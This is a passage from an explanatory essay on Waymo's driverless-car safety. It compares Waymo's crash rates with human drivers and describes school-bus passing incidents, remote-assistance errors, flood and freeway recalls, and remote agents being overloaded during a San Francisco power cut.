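The recent models, from 2018 to 2021, did only a little better than the average car. The two rows imply that they had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims. Not all of them had AEB, and their drivers were not necessarily paying attention.

The IIHS data suggest that giving every driver AEB would not change the comparison much either. About 11% of the human drivers' crash involvements were two-vehicle crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead. If AEB halved these, the human rate would fall by about 5%, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower. Some of those drivers already had AEB, so the change would be even smaller.

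Attention is harder to adjust for. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for those miles. To match Waymo in the IIHS study, sober, attentive drivers would need less than a third of the average number of crashes, including those that other people cause.

Waymo instead simulates an attentive driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. In a 2022 study, its researchers replayed reconstructed fatal crashes that another road user had started. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of them and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This gap is much smaller than the one in the crash records, which suggests that a good part of Waymo's advantage comes from never being drunk or looking at a phone. The study was small, and Waymo built both the software and the simulated driver. It also left out crashes that the driver being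 tested starts, which are rare for an attentive driver.

Even if an attentive driver with automatic emergency braking could be as safe as Waymo, a car company can't guarantee that drivers will pay attention. Partial automation systems try to make them, but there is still no convincing evidence that these systems prevent crashes.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around one. By December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymos in Austin since the start of the school year. Waymo had updated its software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled buses better than people do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It issued a software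 recall but refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, describes another failure. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle had. Over the next minute, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

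The software stopped the car when its uncertainty was high and referred the question to a human agent, as the arrangement requires, but the agent gave the wrong answer to a question that most drivers would find easy. Markey's office wondered whether the cause was network delay or an agent without an American driving licence. Neither seems likely, since the agent was in the United States, where Waymo's delays are shorter, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

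The incident also shows that the company's second safeguard can fail, because the software did not reject bad advice. But five human drivers passed the same bus, so people at the scene weren't reliable either.

In 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

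Remote assistance cannot help with a danger that develops in a second or two. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica braked but hit a nine-year-old child, who had minor injuries. The NTSB's account mentions no action by a remote agent until after the crash, when an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Floods, closed lanes and police

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo's software slowed the cars for standing water on faster roads but did not always stop them. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that engineers had overcorrected for earlier software that stopped in traffic for small puddles, which would be an example of the usual trade-off between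 false alarms and missed dangers.

Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and issued a recall in June after its cars drove into construction zones. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

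California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, and is keeping them off freeways for now. A second recall covers cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, which Waymo could not yet fix. The problem with police extends beyond traffic control. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*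 reports that in late 2025 a Waymo drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn.

Freeways also make it harder for a car to stop and request help. At 65 mph, a car travels 290 metres while it waits ten seconds for an agent to answer, and stopping in a live lane is dangerous. If the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it won't request help.

These failures don't contradict the low crash rates, because both comparisons exclude freeways. They at least partly support the second premise, that people cope better with surprises. Most drivers understand a police officer's raised hand, and most slow down when police cars spread across the road. But construction zones are common, and engineers had clearly planned for them. The software's difficulty may come more from reading temporary and inconsistent signs than from novelty.

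When one person misreads a closed lane, other drivers may still read it correctly, but thousands of cars with the same software may all get it wrong. One update can also correct them all. Waymo restricted its cars' operation in bad weather on the same day as the San Antonio flood. The school bus and construction failures show that a quick update doesn't always solve the problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

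In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets and added to the gridlock. In its own explanation, which is not an official finding, Waymo said its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent an agent a request for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind.

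Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds over each question, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 500 cars each reach a dead traffic signal every two minutes and send a question each time, the agents receive 250 questions a minute. The queue then grows by 110 a minute, even if no other city needs help. A small staff can cover a large fleet on an ordinary day because cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut, flood or earthquake puts them all in the same unfamiliar situation at once.

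When the cars failed, they stopped, which is much safer than driving blindly through a junction. But a stationary car can block a fire engine, and hundreds of them can block streets across a city during an emergency. Waymo could employ more agents, who would be idle most of the time, or let the software cross more junctions without contacting an agent. The second option would shorten the queue of requests, but agents would no longer catch the software's mistakes at those junctions.
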